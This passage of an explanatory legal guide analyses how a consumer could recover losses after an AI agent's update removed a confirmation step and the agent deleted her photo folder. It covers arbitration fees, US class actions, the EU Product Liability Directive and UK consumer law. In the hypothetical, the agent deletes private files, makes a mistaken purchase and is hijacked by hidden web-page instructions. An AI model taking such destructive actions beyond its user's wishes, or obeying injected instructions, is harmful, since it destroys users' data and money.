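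Arbitration costs Ruth more than small claims court and will probably take longer. It makes more sense for a customer whose loss exceeds $12,500 or who needs an arbitrator with time to read technical evidence. California consumers with a gross monthly income below 300% of the federal poverty guidelines can have the administrative fees waived. The AAA's rules also let the parties move a case to small claims court before an arbitrator is appointed, and the AAA then returns the consumer's fee.

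### What 1,000 demands cost the provider

Suppose that Ruth's update reached 2,000,000 subscribers, and that the agent destroyed data belonging to 1,000 of them, including Ruth, causing each a loss of $1,500. Ruth's loss consists of the $900 recovery bill and, if a court or arbitrator accepts the valuation, $600 for the photos the firm could not save. It excludes any refund of her subscription. Together, the 1,000 have lost $1.5 million.

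In a mass arbitration, one law firm or several working together files all 1,000 demands against the provider. The National Law Review explains that plaintiffs' lawyers turned to this method after *Concepcion* because the business must pay most of the fees in each case, including those due before an arbitrator considers the merits.

The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) sets the provider's initial fee at $325 for each of the first 500 cases and $250 for each of the next 500. The provider also owes $450 per case if the AAA appoints the arbitrators directly, and a final fee of $600 per case when a hearing is scheduled. If both fees apply in all 1,000 cases, the provider owes $1,337,500 before any hearing on the default setting.

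NAM's fees come to almost the same amount. It charges $300 per claim at filing, $525 when it begins to form a panel, and $525 shortly before the hearing. If the arbitrators decide from written submissions only, the total falls from $1.35 million to $1.1 million.

The third body, JAMS, applies its mass arbitration procedures only if the parties have agreed to them in writing. Skadden's *JAMS Adopts Mass Arbitration Procedures and Guidelines* (2024) reports a single filing fee of $7,500, of which the consumers together pay at most $2,500. According to LexBlog, JAMS then charges $2,000 or $3,500 for each arbitrator it appoints; it used to charge the same amount for each demand. The provider's bill therefore depends on how many arbitrators share the cases.

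| | AAA | NAM | JAMS, if the parties agreed to its mass procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of demands | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Opening the cases | $287,500 | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Appointing arbitrators | $450,000 | $525,000 | At least $2,000 per arbitrator |
| Final fee before a hearing | $600,000 | $525,000 | None listed |
| Provider's total for 1,000 demands | $1,337,500 | $1,350,000 | $45,000 with 20 arbitrators; about $2 million with 1,000 |
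| Claimants' total | $150,000 | $100,000 | Up to $2,500 |

These totals leave out the arbitrators' pay. At three hours per case, their pay would add $900,000 at the AAA and $1.89 million at NAM. The JAMS total also leaves out the pay of the official who organises the cases and a 13% case management fee.

A provider that fought all 1,000 claims at the AAA would therefore spend over $2.2 million on fees, more than the claimants lost, even if it won every case. A liability cap of $120 would limit the claims to $120,000 in total, but the provider would still owe the same fees to contest them. Mass arbitration may be the only route where the cap makes little difference to a settlement.

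Companies object that mass arbitration puts just as much pressure on them when the claims are weak, and the fee schedules support this, since a false claim costs as much to open as a true one. But the companies also chose contracts that require separate proceedings. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a delivery company had required its couriers to arbitrate individually, then resisted when more than 5,000 of them did so. A federal judge in San Francisco had little sympathy for the company and ordered it to arbitrate their claims.

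### Paying late and proving who the claimants are

O'Melveny describes a 2019 California statute under which a company materially breaches the arbitration agreement if it fails to pay arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date. The customer can then go to court. NAM warns businesses that it cannot extend this deadline unless all the parties agree.

The statute became less strict in 2025, when the California Supreme Court held in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* that a company does not automatically lose its right to arbitrate if its late payment was an honest mistake. A provider that deliberately refused to pay $287,500 would still risk losing that right, and the AAA may also decline to handle its future consumer cases.

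The arbitration bodies have made it cheaper for companies to contest a mass filing early. The AAA first charges the business $8,125 for an official who can decide whether the lawyers filed the demands properly, and it charges per-case fees only after that. Goodwin (2024) calculates that a company facing 10,000 cases used to pay $15.375 million before it could contest procedural matters. Under the fees the AAA introduced in January 2024, the equivalent figure is $5.875 million, about 62% less.

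Claimants also have to show that they are customers. In a case against Samsung, tens of thousands of consumers asked a court to make the company arbitrate and pay its fees. They lost, according to Mayer Brown (2025), because they filed only copies of their arbitration demands, a spreadsheet of contact details and standard copies of Samsung's terms. Receipts, order numbers or sworn declarations could have been enough. Ruth can meet that standard with her subscription receipts. A law firm that signed up 1,000 people through online advertisements would need the same proof from each of them, as well as evidence that the agent deleted something.

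### How companies rewrote their clauses

Many companies have responded to mass arbitration by requiring arbitrators to hear similar claims in batches. OpenAI's clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, has National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM) group similar claims into batches of up to 50.

Batching could remove most of the cost by turning the 1,000 demands into 20 batches. If NAM charged for each batch as one ordinary case, the provider would pay $2,280 per batch, or $45,600 in total, before the arbitrator's time. That is about 97% less than $1.35 million. When a company's contract departs from the published schedule, NAM's administrator decides which fees apply, so a provider cannot be sure of that saving until NAM has ruled.

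Batching can help claimants because one arbitrator can hear the evidence about the default once and apply it to 50 people's claims, much as a judge would in a small class action. But different arbitrators may reach opposite conclusions about the same default, so Ruth's result would depend partly on which batch she was in.

Delay is a more serious problem, because some clauses allow only a few cases to proceed at a time. Verizon's clause allowed ten. In 2022, a federal judge in California estimated that the last of about 2,700 customers might wait 156 years for a result, and refused to enforce the arbitration agreement. The court in *Heckman* also refused to enforce Ticketmaster's version, which used binding test cases. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend because its batches do not have to wait for one another.

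Other companies make it harder to file. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) cites Samsung, which requires each claimant to take part personally in a settlement conference before filing. A conference can help someone with a real loss, since the company has to listen to her. The requirement also discourages people who gave a law firm their name and then forgot about it.

To take part in a mass arbitration, Ruth needs a law firm that has found at least 24 others with a similar complaint. The firm will probably keep about a third of any settlement, so if the provider paid each claimant $1,000, she would receive around $667. That is less than she could win in small claims court, but the lawyers would do the work and usually pay the filing fee in advance.

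### What Rule 23 requires

A class action avoids per-case fees, but a judge must first agree that the members' claims belong together. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions in federal court, and California's state courts apply similar ones. Plaintiffs who want a class must prove each condition, not just allege it.

The class must be too large for all its members to practically join one ordinary lawsuit. Courts in the Ninth Circuit routinely accept 40 members, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), which certified classes of Tesla buyers. The 1,000 subscribers who lost data would easily meet this requirement.

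Their claims must also share at least one question whose answer would help resolve them all. The person who represents the class must have a typical claim, and neither that person nor the lawyers may have a conflict of interest with the other members. Ruth could represent people who lost files, but she would be a poor choice for a claim about advertising because she may never have read the product page.

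A class that wants money must meet two further conditions under Rule 23(b)(3). A class action must be better than the alternatives, which is easy to show when hardly anyone could afford to sue alone. The common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, a condition lawyers call predominance. If a trial would soon turn into 1,000 separate hearings, the judge should refuse to certify the class.

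A class that asks only for an injunction must show that the defendant treated the whole group the same way and that one order would help everyone in it, but it does not have to show predominance. Claims over a default setting fit these requirements well, although *Thele v. Google* suggests that a federal judge may see no need for an order when each user can change the setting.

### One default, but different losses

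When a provider sends one default to everyone, customers' claims raise common questions, such as whether it was reasonable to let the agent delete files without keeping a copy, what the company's tests had shown, and whether the notice explained the change. The evidence on these questions is in the provider's own records and is the same for every customer. If each subscriber had instead chosen a permission mode from a menu, the provider could ask about 2,000,000 individual choices.

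But showing that a company treated all its customers the same way does not prove that all of them were harmed. In *Ambrosio v. Progressive*, drivers challenged an adjustment that an insurer made when valuing their written-off cars. The Ninth Circuit refused to let them proceed as a class. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Denial of Class Certification Finding Lack of Predominance* (2025) explains that the adjustment did not by itself show that every driver had received too little, so each driver would have needed individual evidence. The court distinguished this problem from a dispute over how much each class member lost, which cannot defeat certification on its own.

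For the 1,000 subscribers, causation is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the losses. The provider would want to ask each person which permission mode was on, whether the agent or another program deleted the files, and whether the person would have refused the deletion. Their settings would probably vary widely, since many users loosen the agent's checks at some point.

Customers also differ in whether they kept backups, and in a negligence claim each customer's share of the blame would depend partly on that. A consumer protection claim usually doesn't require dividing blame, so a class lawyer has good reason to rely on one instead.

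Class members may also have used different versions of the software. *Lessin v. Ford* concerned a steering defect in trucks from model years 2005 to 2019. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks* (2026) reports that the appeals court partly reversed the certification because the trial judge had not examined closely enough whether common evidence could prove the defect. An agent's provider may release several versions in a month and replace the underlying model. The class would need a defect that all the versions shared, such as the lack of an undo feature.

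A narrow class definition can remove some of these differences. A lawyer might limit the class to people who never changed the setting, whose logs show a deletion that the automated check allowed, and who paid a recovery firm within 60 days. The provider's records and the invoices would show who belonged. This class would leave out many people with real losses, but a court would be much more likely to certify it.

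### Customers exposed to the default but not harmed

Of the 2,000,000 subscribers, 1,999,000 lost no files. They cannot claim damages in federal court merely because the agent might have deleted something. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it marked many innocent people. A class of 8,185 people sued. During the period at issue, TransUnion sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to businesses such as lenders. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion did not send their reports to any business in that period.

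The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 class members had standing to claim damages over the false alerts. The majority compared the others to people insulted in a letter that the writer left in a drawer. A risk of future harm can justify an injunction if the harm is serious and imminent enough, but it does not justify damages if the harm never occurs. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought a company's breach of a duty owed to each person should be enough for standing.

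An unsafe default that deleted nothing caused no concrete injury by itself, but overpaying for a subscription is a concrete injury even if every file is intact. The 1,999,000 subscribers who lost no files therefore need the price-premium theory, and evidence that a false promise raised the price.

Fixed statutory damages would not remove this requirement, though they explain why class lawyers often prefer privacy cases. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* describes a proposed class action filed against OpenAI in May 2026, despite the arbitration clause and class waiver in the company's terms. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI let third parties collect what users typed into ChatGPT, and estimates that the class has millions of members. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 per violation, so nobody would have to value each person's data, but no similar fixed sum applies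 to a deleted photo.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing. But in California, private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so moving to state court would not help a subscriber who had only been at risk.

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether a judge can certify a class that includes uninjured people. It agreed to decide that question in 2025, in a case against the laboratory company Labcorp, but dismissed the case without answering it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Individual Inquiries About Injury Preclude Class Certification*, courts in the Ninth Circuit must still ask whether individual questions about who was injured would predominate. A class with some uninjured members may still be certified. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drake v. Bayer Healthcare LLC* (2025), a divided Ninth Circuit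 panel upheld a class in April 2026, after the Chamber had asked it to forbid classes with many possibly uninjured members.

### The Tesla self-driving class

The Tesla litigation shows how a court can define a class to account for an arbitration clause, and how easily an appeals court can undo it. From October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla stated on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Thomas LoSavio, who had paid $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package and $5,000 for a related one, alleged that this was false.

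Lin certified two classes of California buyers who had paid separately for Full Self-Driving. The first covered people who bought it between October 20, 2016 and May 19, 2017, before the arbitration clause applied. The second covered people who bought it between May 19, 2017 and July 31, 2024 and had opted out of arbitration. Buyers who had accepted the clause and not opted out were in neither class. Lin also certified a third class, for an injunction, made up of members of the first two who still wanted to buy the package but could not trust Tesla's advertising.

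The main dispute was whether all these buyers had seen the statement. Lin reasoned that Tesla sells directly to customers and does not use traditional advertising, so people spending thousands of dollars would almost certainly have read the page describing the package. Tesla responded that in December 2019, over 11 million people visited the site but only about 14,000 opened that page. Lin replied that most visitors were not there to buy the package, which is a fair criticism of the figures but does not prove that the buyers read the page.

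Lin was stricter about a second statement, Elon Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Musk had made it four times, mostly on Twitter, and Lin found no evidence that nearly every buyer had encountered it. But she rejected Tesla's argument that different versions of the hardware required separate proof, because an expert had identified weaknesses common to all of them, such as sensors that worked poorly in bad weather.

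On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the certification of a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what buyers had seen before they paid. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *LoSavio v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the court held that common questions did not predominate because the plaintiffs had not shown exposure across the class. The court did not decide whether Tesla's statement was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. No decision on that request had been reported by early December 2026.

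The ruling weakens a class action based on a help page, but it matters much less if the statement was on a screen that every customer had to go through to subscribe. In a 2025 case about a product sold as "oil-free", the same court upheld a class because nobody disputed that all the buyers had been exposed to those words, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Class Certification Based on Unexecuted Damages Model* (2025). The words "always asks before deleting anything" would work like that label if Ruth's provider put them on the payment screen, but the provider would rely on the Tesla decision if they were three clicks away.

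Exposure alone may not be enough to certify a class. In *Rusoff v. The Happy Group, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit reversed certification of a class of people who had bought eggs labelled "pasture raised". The plaintiffs had no proof that the label deceived buyers across the class. A promise to ask before deleting leaves less room for interpretation than "pasture raised", but the lawyers should still survey ordinary subscribers on how they understand it.

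The Tesla owners first sued in September 2022, and Lin certified the classes in August 2025. Mealey's *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026) reports that the case was paused in January 2026 during the appeal, so four years after suing, the buyers have had no trial and have no final class certification.

### Two possible classes from one update

Ruth's update could lead to two class actions, one for the 1,000 people who lost data and one for all 2,000,000 subscribers. The second would claim that the provider charged subscribers for a safeguard it had already removed. Suppose experts find that the false promise accounted for 5% of the $20 monthly price and stayed online for two months. Each subscriber then overpaid by $1 a month, or $2 in total, and the whole group overpaid by $4 million.

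| | Price-premium class | Lost-data class |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Claim per member | $2 | $1,500 |
| Total claim | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| Common evidence | The promise, the price and a survey | The design, the company's tests and the notice |
| Individual questions | Whether each subscriber saw the promise | Permission mode, cause, backups and value |
| Chance of certification | Fair to good if the payment screen showed the promise | Poor, unless the lawyers define the class narrowly |

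The price-premium class is easier to certify because everyone paid the same price and, if the facts are favourable, read the same sentence, but it does almost nothing for people who lost data. If the provider paid the full $4 million, the lawyers received 25% and notices and payments cost $500,000, each subscriber would get $1.25. The 1,000 people who lost data would get $1,250 in total, less than a thousandth of their losses.

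It could even leave them worse off. A class settlement normally binds every member who does not opt out, and companies usually insist on a broad release of related claims. If Ruth ignored an email about a $1.25 payment, she might give up her claim for $1,500. She should read the release and opt out unless it clearly excludes lost files. A judge should also ask whether somebody who lost nothing can fairly represent people who would give up claims like hers.

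The lawyers could try to combine the two. Rule 23 allows a judge to create subclasses, or to certify only certain questions, such as whether the default was unreasonably dangerous. If the subscribers won on that question, the 1,000 could prove their own losses in short separate proceedings. A settlement could be simpler, with claimants submitting a form and an invoice to receive a fixed payment for each type of loss. A lost-data class is also easier to certify for settlement, because the judge does not have to consider how to manage a trial.

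Combining the claims might also change which court hears them. A company can usually move a class action to federal court if the claims total more than $5 million and at least one class member is from a different state than the company. The premium claims total $4 million, but adding the lost-data claims raises that to $5.5 million. A lawyer who wanted to stay in state court, where restitution is easier to obtain, might keep the two sets of claims separate. The provider could argue that legal fees also count toward the $5 million.

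These totals assume that the provider has no enforceable class waiver. If its terms instead resembled OpenAI's and one subscriber in 200 had opted out of arbitration, a class like Tesla's would shrink to 10,000 people with $20,000 in premium claims, less than the survey would cost. About five of them would have lost data, too few for any class. The arbitration clause would protect the provider more than all the arguments about backups and settings.

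People who never accepted the terms do not have this problem. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a proposed class action against Granola, which makes an AI notetaking app. The plaintiff never used the app but says that another participant's copy recorded her in online meetings. Lawyers could propose a similar class for people like Ruth's sister Miriam, whose documents disappeared from folders they shared with a user. They would first have to find at least 40 or so such people, and the legal theory in the Granola case is untested.

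### Which route to take

Ruth should start with small claims court if the provider's terms allow it, because it is cheap and quick and she could recover the whole $1,500. Joining a mass arbitration would be better if a firm with many similar clients has already filed, especially if the liability cap is likely to hold, because the provider may still settle to avoid the arbitration fees. She should ask the firm what share it keeps and whether she can refuse an offer that the other clients accept.

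Waiting for a class action makes sense mainly for people who lost too little to pursue a claim any other way. Filing a class action generally suspends the legal deadline for class members' individual claims, so Ruth would not necessarily lose her rights by waiting. But the suspension would not protect her if the lawyers had defined the class too narrowly to include her, and her evidence would get older while she waited.

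| Claimant's position | Route | Claimant's own cost | Likely time | Realistic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with a log, an invoice and a clear promise | Small claims court | $30 plus the cost of serving papers | One to three months | Up to $1,500, or $120 if the cap holds |
| A customer who lost more than $12,500 | Individual arbitration, if the terms require it | $225 | Several months | The full loss at best; a cap could remove most of it |
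| Ruth, if one firm has hundreds of similar clients | Mass arbitration | $100 to $150, usually advanced by the firm | Months, or years if the clause delays later cases | About $667 from a $1,000 settlement |
| The 1,000 who lost data, if no class waiver applies | Lost-data class | Nothing in advance | Several years | Up to about $1,125 after legal fees, if a judge certifies the class |
| A subscriber who lost no files | Price-premium class | Nothing | Four years or more if the provider fights as Tesla did | About $1.25 |

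## Claims in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If Ruth lived in Germany or France, an arbitration clause would be very unlikely to keep her out of court, and a court would probably not enforce a liability cap. A new product liability law would also count her deleted photos as damage. She would still have to show that the default setting was unsafe, and in Germany she would probably recover little more than her repair bill.

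Suppose she lives in Cologne and starts paying €20 a month for the agent in March 2026. In January 2027 an update replaces her default with the automated check. The agent deletes the photo folder the next morning, and a recovery firm charges her €900 to restore half of it.

### Which products the new rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. Under both the old and new rules, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product, did not mention data, and excluded the first €500 of property damage. The new directive covers software however the customer gets it, including through the cloud, so Ruth does not have to argue about whether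 software is a product or a service, as she would in the United States.

The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start a day earlier. Some official summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the uncorrected date.

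Ruth subscribed nine months before the cut-off, so the provider will say that the 1985 rules still govern her agent. Her answer is that the January update created a new product. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles), software that an update substantially modifies counts as supplied again on the day of the update. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it does two things:

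- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk

The provider could reply that it had foreseen the automated check in its risk assessment, because the check was always a menu option, and that the check stops more dangerous commands than people do. Ruth would say that before January nothing could disappear while she was out. I would not say either side is more likely to win. This dispute would not arise for a customer who first installs the agent in 2027.

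### What Ruth must prove

Ruth has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them.

The damage is easy to establish if the files were private. The directive covers the destruction of data "not used for professional purposes", and the European Union gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example. Damage to a laptop used for both work and family is covered, but the loss of a file used even partly for work is not. If Ruth had sold some of the photos, she could not claim for those. The law professor's lecture notes and PocketOS's database would also fall outside the directive.

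A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Ruth does not have to propose an alternative design, as she might under an American risk-utility test, though one would help her. Several parts of the directive favour her:

- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a pop-up that she dismissed would not decide the case.
- Foreseeable use includes mistakes from a lack of concentration, which covers people who approve prompts by reflex.
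- If a product exists to prevent damage, a court considers whether it failed to do so. The automated check exists for that reason, although it is a component and not a separate product.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

The provision most helpful to the provider is that a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. So Ruth could not win just by pointing to YoloFS, the file system that can undo an agent's deletions.

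To prove causation, she needs the same log and recovery report as in California. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", so the directive's rules on evidence matter a lot.

Once Ruth has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the automated check. The court can also require the provider to compile what it knows into new documents that she can understand. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

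If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the damage was caused by an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes family photos to free up space is a less obvious case, because the command did what the agent issued it to do. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many software products to have a "secure by default configuration". It is untested whether this requirement covers permission modes or only protection against hackers.

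The most useful presumption covers technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, Ruth only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

### The provider's defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. That defence fails if a software update under the manufacturer's control caused the defect, so the provider could not rely on the agent having been safe in March. The provider could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge at the time, but this would be difficult because so many deletions had been reported by 2026.

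As in California, the court may reduce the award for Ruth's own fault. The directive's example of a careless user is someone who fails to install an update, but Ruth's problem began with an update. A third party's act does not reduce the award, so if hidden instructions on a web page had hijacked a defective agent, the provider would owe her the full amount and would have to pursue the attacker itself.

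She can also claim against the company that supplied the underlying model if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company.

### What lost data is worth

The directive covers the cost of recovering data, so she has a valid claim for the €900. If she could restore the photos from a backup for free, she would not automatically have a claim for their loss.

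National law decides how much a claimant can recover for non-material harm. German law allows compensation for it only in listed situations, such as injury to a person's body or health, and grief over lost photos is not among them. French courts are more generous, and in 1962 France's highest civil court upheld compensation for an owner's distress at the death of a racehorse called Lunus. A French judge could therefore award compensation for the loss of irreplaceable family photos, though the amount would be hard to predict.

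The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a purchase the agent made by mistake. Ruth would have to base a claim for the $1,900 airline ticket on contract law or the payment rules.

### Has the country adopted the directive?

Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. Many were still preparing legislation at the end of 2025. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act that December, and France has to amend the product liability rules in its Civil Code. A claimant should check that the national law is in force before relying on the new rules. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures that each country has reported.

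If a country adopts the directive late, its consumers are left with a gap in protection. Under *Faccini Dori* (1994), a consumer cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they could hardly interpret a statute that covers only injury and damaged things to include deleted data. Ruth might then sue the state for adopting the law late, though that would be a lot of effort to recover €900.

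She would have other claims in the meantime. Germany's ordinary tort law covers careless damage to property, and at least one German appeals court has treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it.

### Caps and arbitration clauses

The Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. For other claims, consumers' main protection against such terms is the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. Under it, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes clauses that require consumers to resolve disputes only through arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules, and clauses that inappropriately limit consumers' rights when a company performs the contract badly.

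In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must annul an arbitration award if the arbitration clause was unfair, even though the customer had not objected during the arbitration. National rules go further. French law always treats a term as unfair if it reduces a consumer's compensation for a trader's breach, and German law invalidates standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that national courts may not rewrite unfair terms, so a judge cannot raise an unfair liability cap to a reasonable figure, and a company that sets its cap too low risks having no cap at all.

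The providers' European terms reflect these rules to different degrees.

| Terms | Where a consumer can sue | Governing law | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, European Economic Area (EEA) and UK | Local courts | Law of the consumer's home | None for personal use |
| Anthropic, EEA | Ireland or local courts | Irish law, or local law in local courts | Greater of €100 or six months' fees |
| Anthropic, UK | England, or the consumer's home courts within the UK | English law | Greater of £100 or six months' fees |

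OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain no arbitration clause. The company promises reasonable skill and care. Even if it acted diligently, it accepts responsibility for loss that its breach caused or that was reasonably foreseeable when the customer agreed to the terms. Ruth could argue that an agent deleting the wrong files is foreseeable. Business customers, however, are subject to the same liability cap as Americans, as well as California law and the courts of San Francisco, so a freelancer who uses a personal account for work should read the addendum at the end.

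Anthropic keeps its liability cap in the EEA, where it would limit Ruth to €120, but its terms do not limit liability where doing so would be unlawful. This exception probably removes the cap from most of her claim, although a customer who reads only the figure may not realize it. European users are still responsible for "all Actions", but their terms omit the American clause that makes consumers indemnify the company.

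Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examine the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of an EU consumer and raise concerns about how those terms deal with responsibility and liability. An unenforceable clause can still do harm if it persuades someone not to complain.

### A changed default as faulty software

The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires digital products to match the contract and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. For a subscription, this requirement applies throughout the contract, and the provider normally has to prove that the product met it when the problem appeared. If the product is faulty, the consumer can first ask for a repair, and then for a lower price or an end to the contract.

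The directive also has a rule on updates that fits Ruth's case better than anything in American law. A provider may change a subscription beyond what is needed to keep it in order only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The provider must explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the customer. If the change makes the product noticeably worse for the customer, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email, and either allow 30 days to leave free of charge or keep the old version available.

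A vague pop-up on the morning of the change would not meet those conditions if the new default was worse for Ruth. The provider would argue that the new default was an improvement. Ruth could answer that an agent that no longer asks before deleting is worse for someone who relied on being asked. Her argument would be much weaker if she could still restore the old setting with one click and the provider had told her so.

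A price reduction would bring her very little, since the agent worked as promised until January. Whether she can also claim damages depends on national law. In Germany, a company that breaches a contract must show that it was not at fault, so a contract claim may be her simplest way to recover the €900 if the new product liability rules do not apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both serve EEA customers through Irish companies. Ruth could bring a claim against either without hiring a lawyer by using the European Small Claims Procedure, a mostly written process for cross-border disputes of up to €5,000.

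### Who may sue for a group

The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every member state to let approved bodies sue for consumers, both to stop a practice and to obtain compensation. Unlike in an American class action, neither an individual consumer nor a law firm looking for clients can lead the case. To sue in another member state, a private organisation must be a non-profit with a genuine consumer protection purpose, have at least a year of public activity, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case.

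In Germany, the organisation must show that the case may affect at least 50 consumers, who join by entering their names in a public register. Their claims must be essentially alike, so the individual differences that cause problems for American class actions could also split this group. France, which reformed its group action in 2025, also requires people to join. Ruth would pay little or nothing, but a consumer association would have to choose her problem over many others.

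### Industry objections and the withdrawn AI directive

Technology companies and their trade associations opposed parts of the new product liability rules during the negotiations. They argued that strict liability suits physical goods better than software that changes every week, that the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

The most serious objection concerns proof, because a provider may struggle to disprove a defect in a model that nobody fully understands. But the easier standard applies only when proof is excessively difficult, and even then the claimant must show that the defect is likely, which is close to what a Californian claimant must prove in an ordinary case. Lawmakers also limited companies' costs by excluding professional data, partly to avoid too many lawsuits. A business that runs its sales system through a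 €20 plan therefore cannot use the directive to claim millions for a lost database.

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the new product rules made the law unnecessary, which was largely true for Ruth. The law would have been more useful to a freelancer who loses client files or someone whose agent causes a purely financial loss.

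### If Ruth lived in Leeds

The new directive does not apply in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old European model, and it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under it. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, has been reviewing the act. For now, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 is more useful.

Section 46 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies when digital content supplied under a contract, including free software, damages a consumer's device or other digital content. The damage must be of a kind that would not have happened if the trader had used reasonable care and skill. The consumer can then ask the trader for a repair or an appropriate payment, and can sue for either.

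Ruth's difficulty is the test of reasonable care, which again raises the question of whether the automated check was safer than human approval. The provider might also argue that home photos are not "digital content", which the act defines as data produced *and supplied* in digital form. The wording gives this argument some support, though it seems a poor reason to protect a purchased film but not wedding photos.

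A trader may use a fair contract term to limit its liability under section 46, but it cannot exclude or restrict its duties to supply digital content that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Those duties still apply after an update. If the product page promised that the agent always asks before deleting, Ruth should therefore rely mainly on the duty to supply content as described and use section 46 as a second argument.

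In its British terms, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss caused by its breach or negligence, but its cap would limit Ruth's recovery to £120. The cap does not apply where the law forbids a limit, so it should not affect a claim that the agent was not as described. A provider might argue that its agent is a service rather than digital content. If the agent were a service, the provider would owe Ruth reasonable care and could not limit its liability to less than the price she had paid.

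An arbitration clause would not help the provider either if the consumer's claim is for £5,000 or less, because British law automatically treats such a clause as unfair.

### British group claims and the regulator

Britain has no general class action for consumers. Claims that include everyone who does not opt out exist mainly in competition law, which has little bearing on losses such as deleted photos. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim for damages on behalf of some four million iPhone users over secret tracking, because nobody had proved what each user had suffered. Courts can manage similar cases together, but each person has to bring a claim.

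That leaves a larger role for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Most of the examples in the guidance are about shops and customer service, but one is about a business that provides its service through an agent.

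On November 24, 2026, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law covers personal agents. Companies must use fair terms and give people clear information, without leaving out anything important, both when they sign up and while they use the product. Changing a default without telling users could break the rule on information even if the original sales page was accurate.

The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) suggests more specific measures for a hypothetical shopping and finance agent: mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, strong audit logs, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. These are illustrations, not legal requirements, but Ruth could cite them as evidence of what a careful provider would do.

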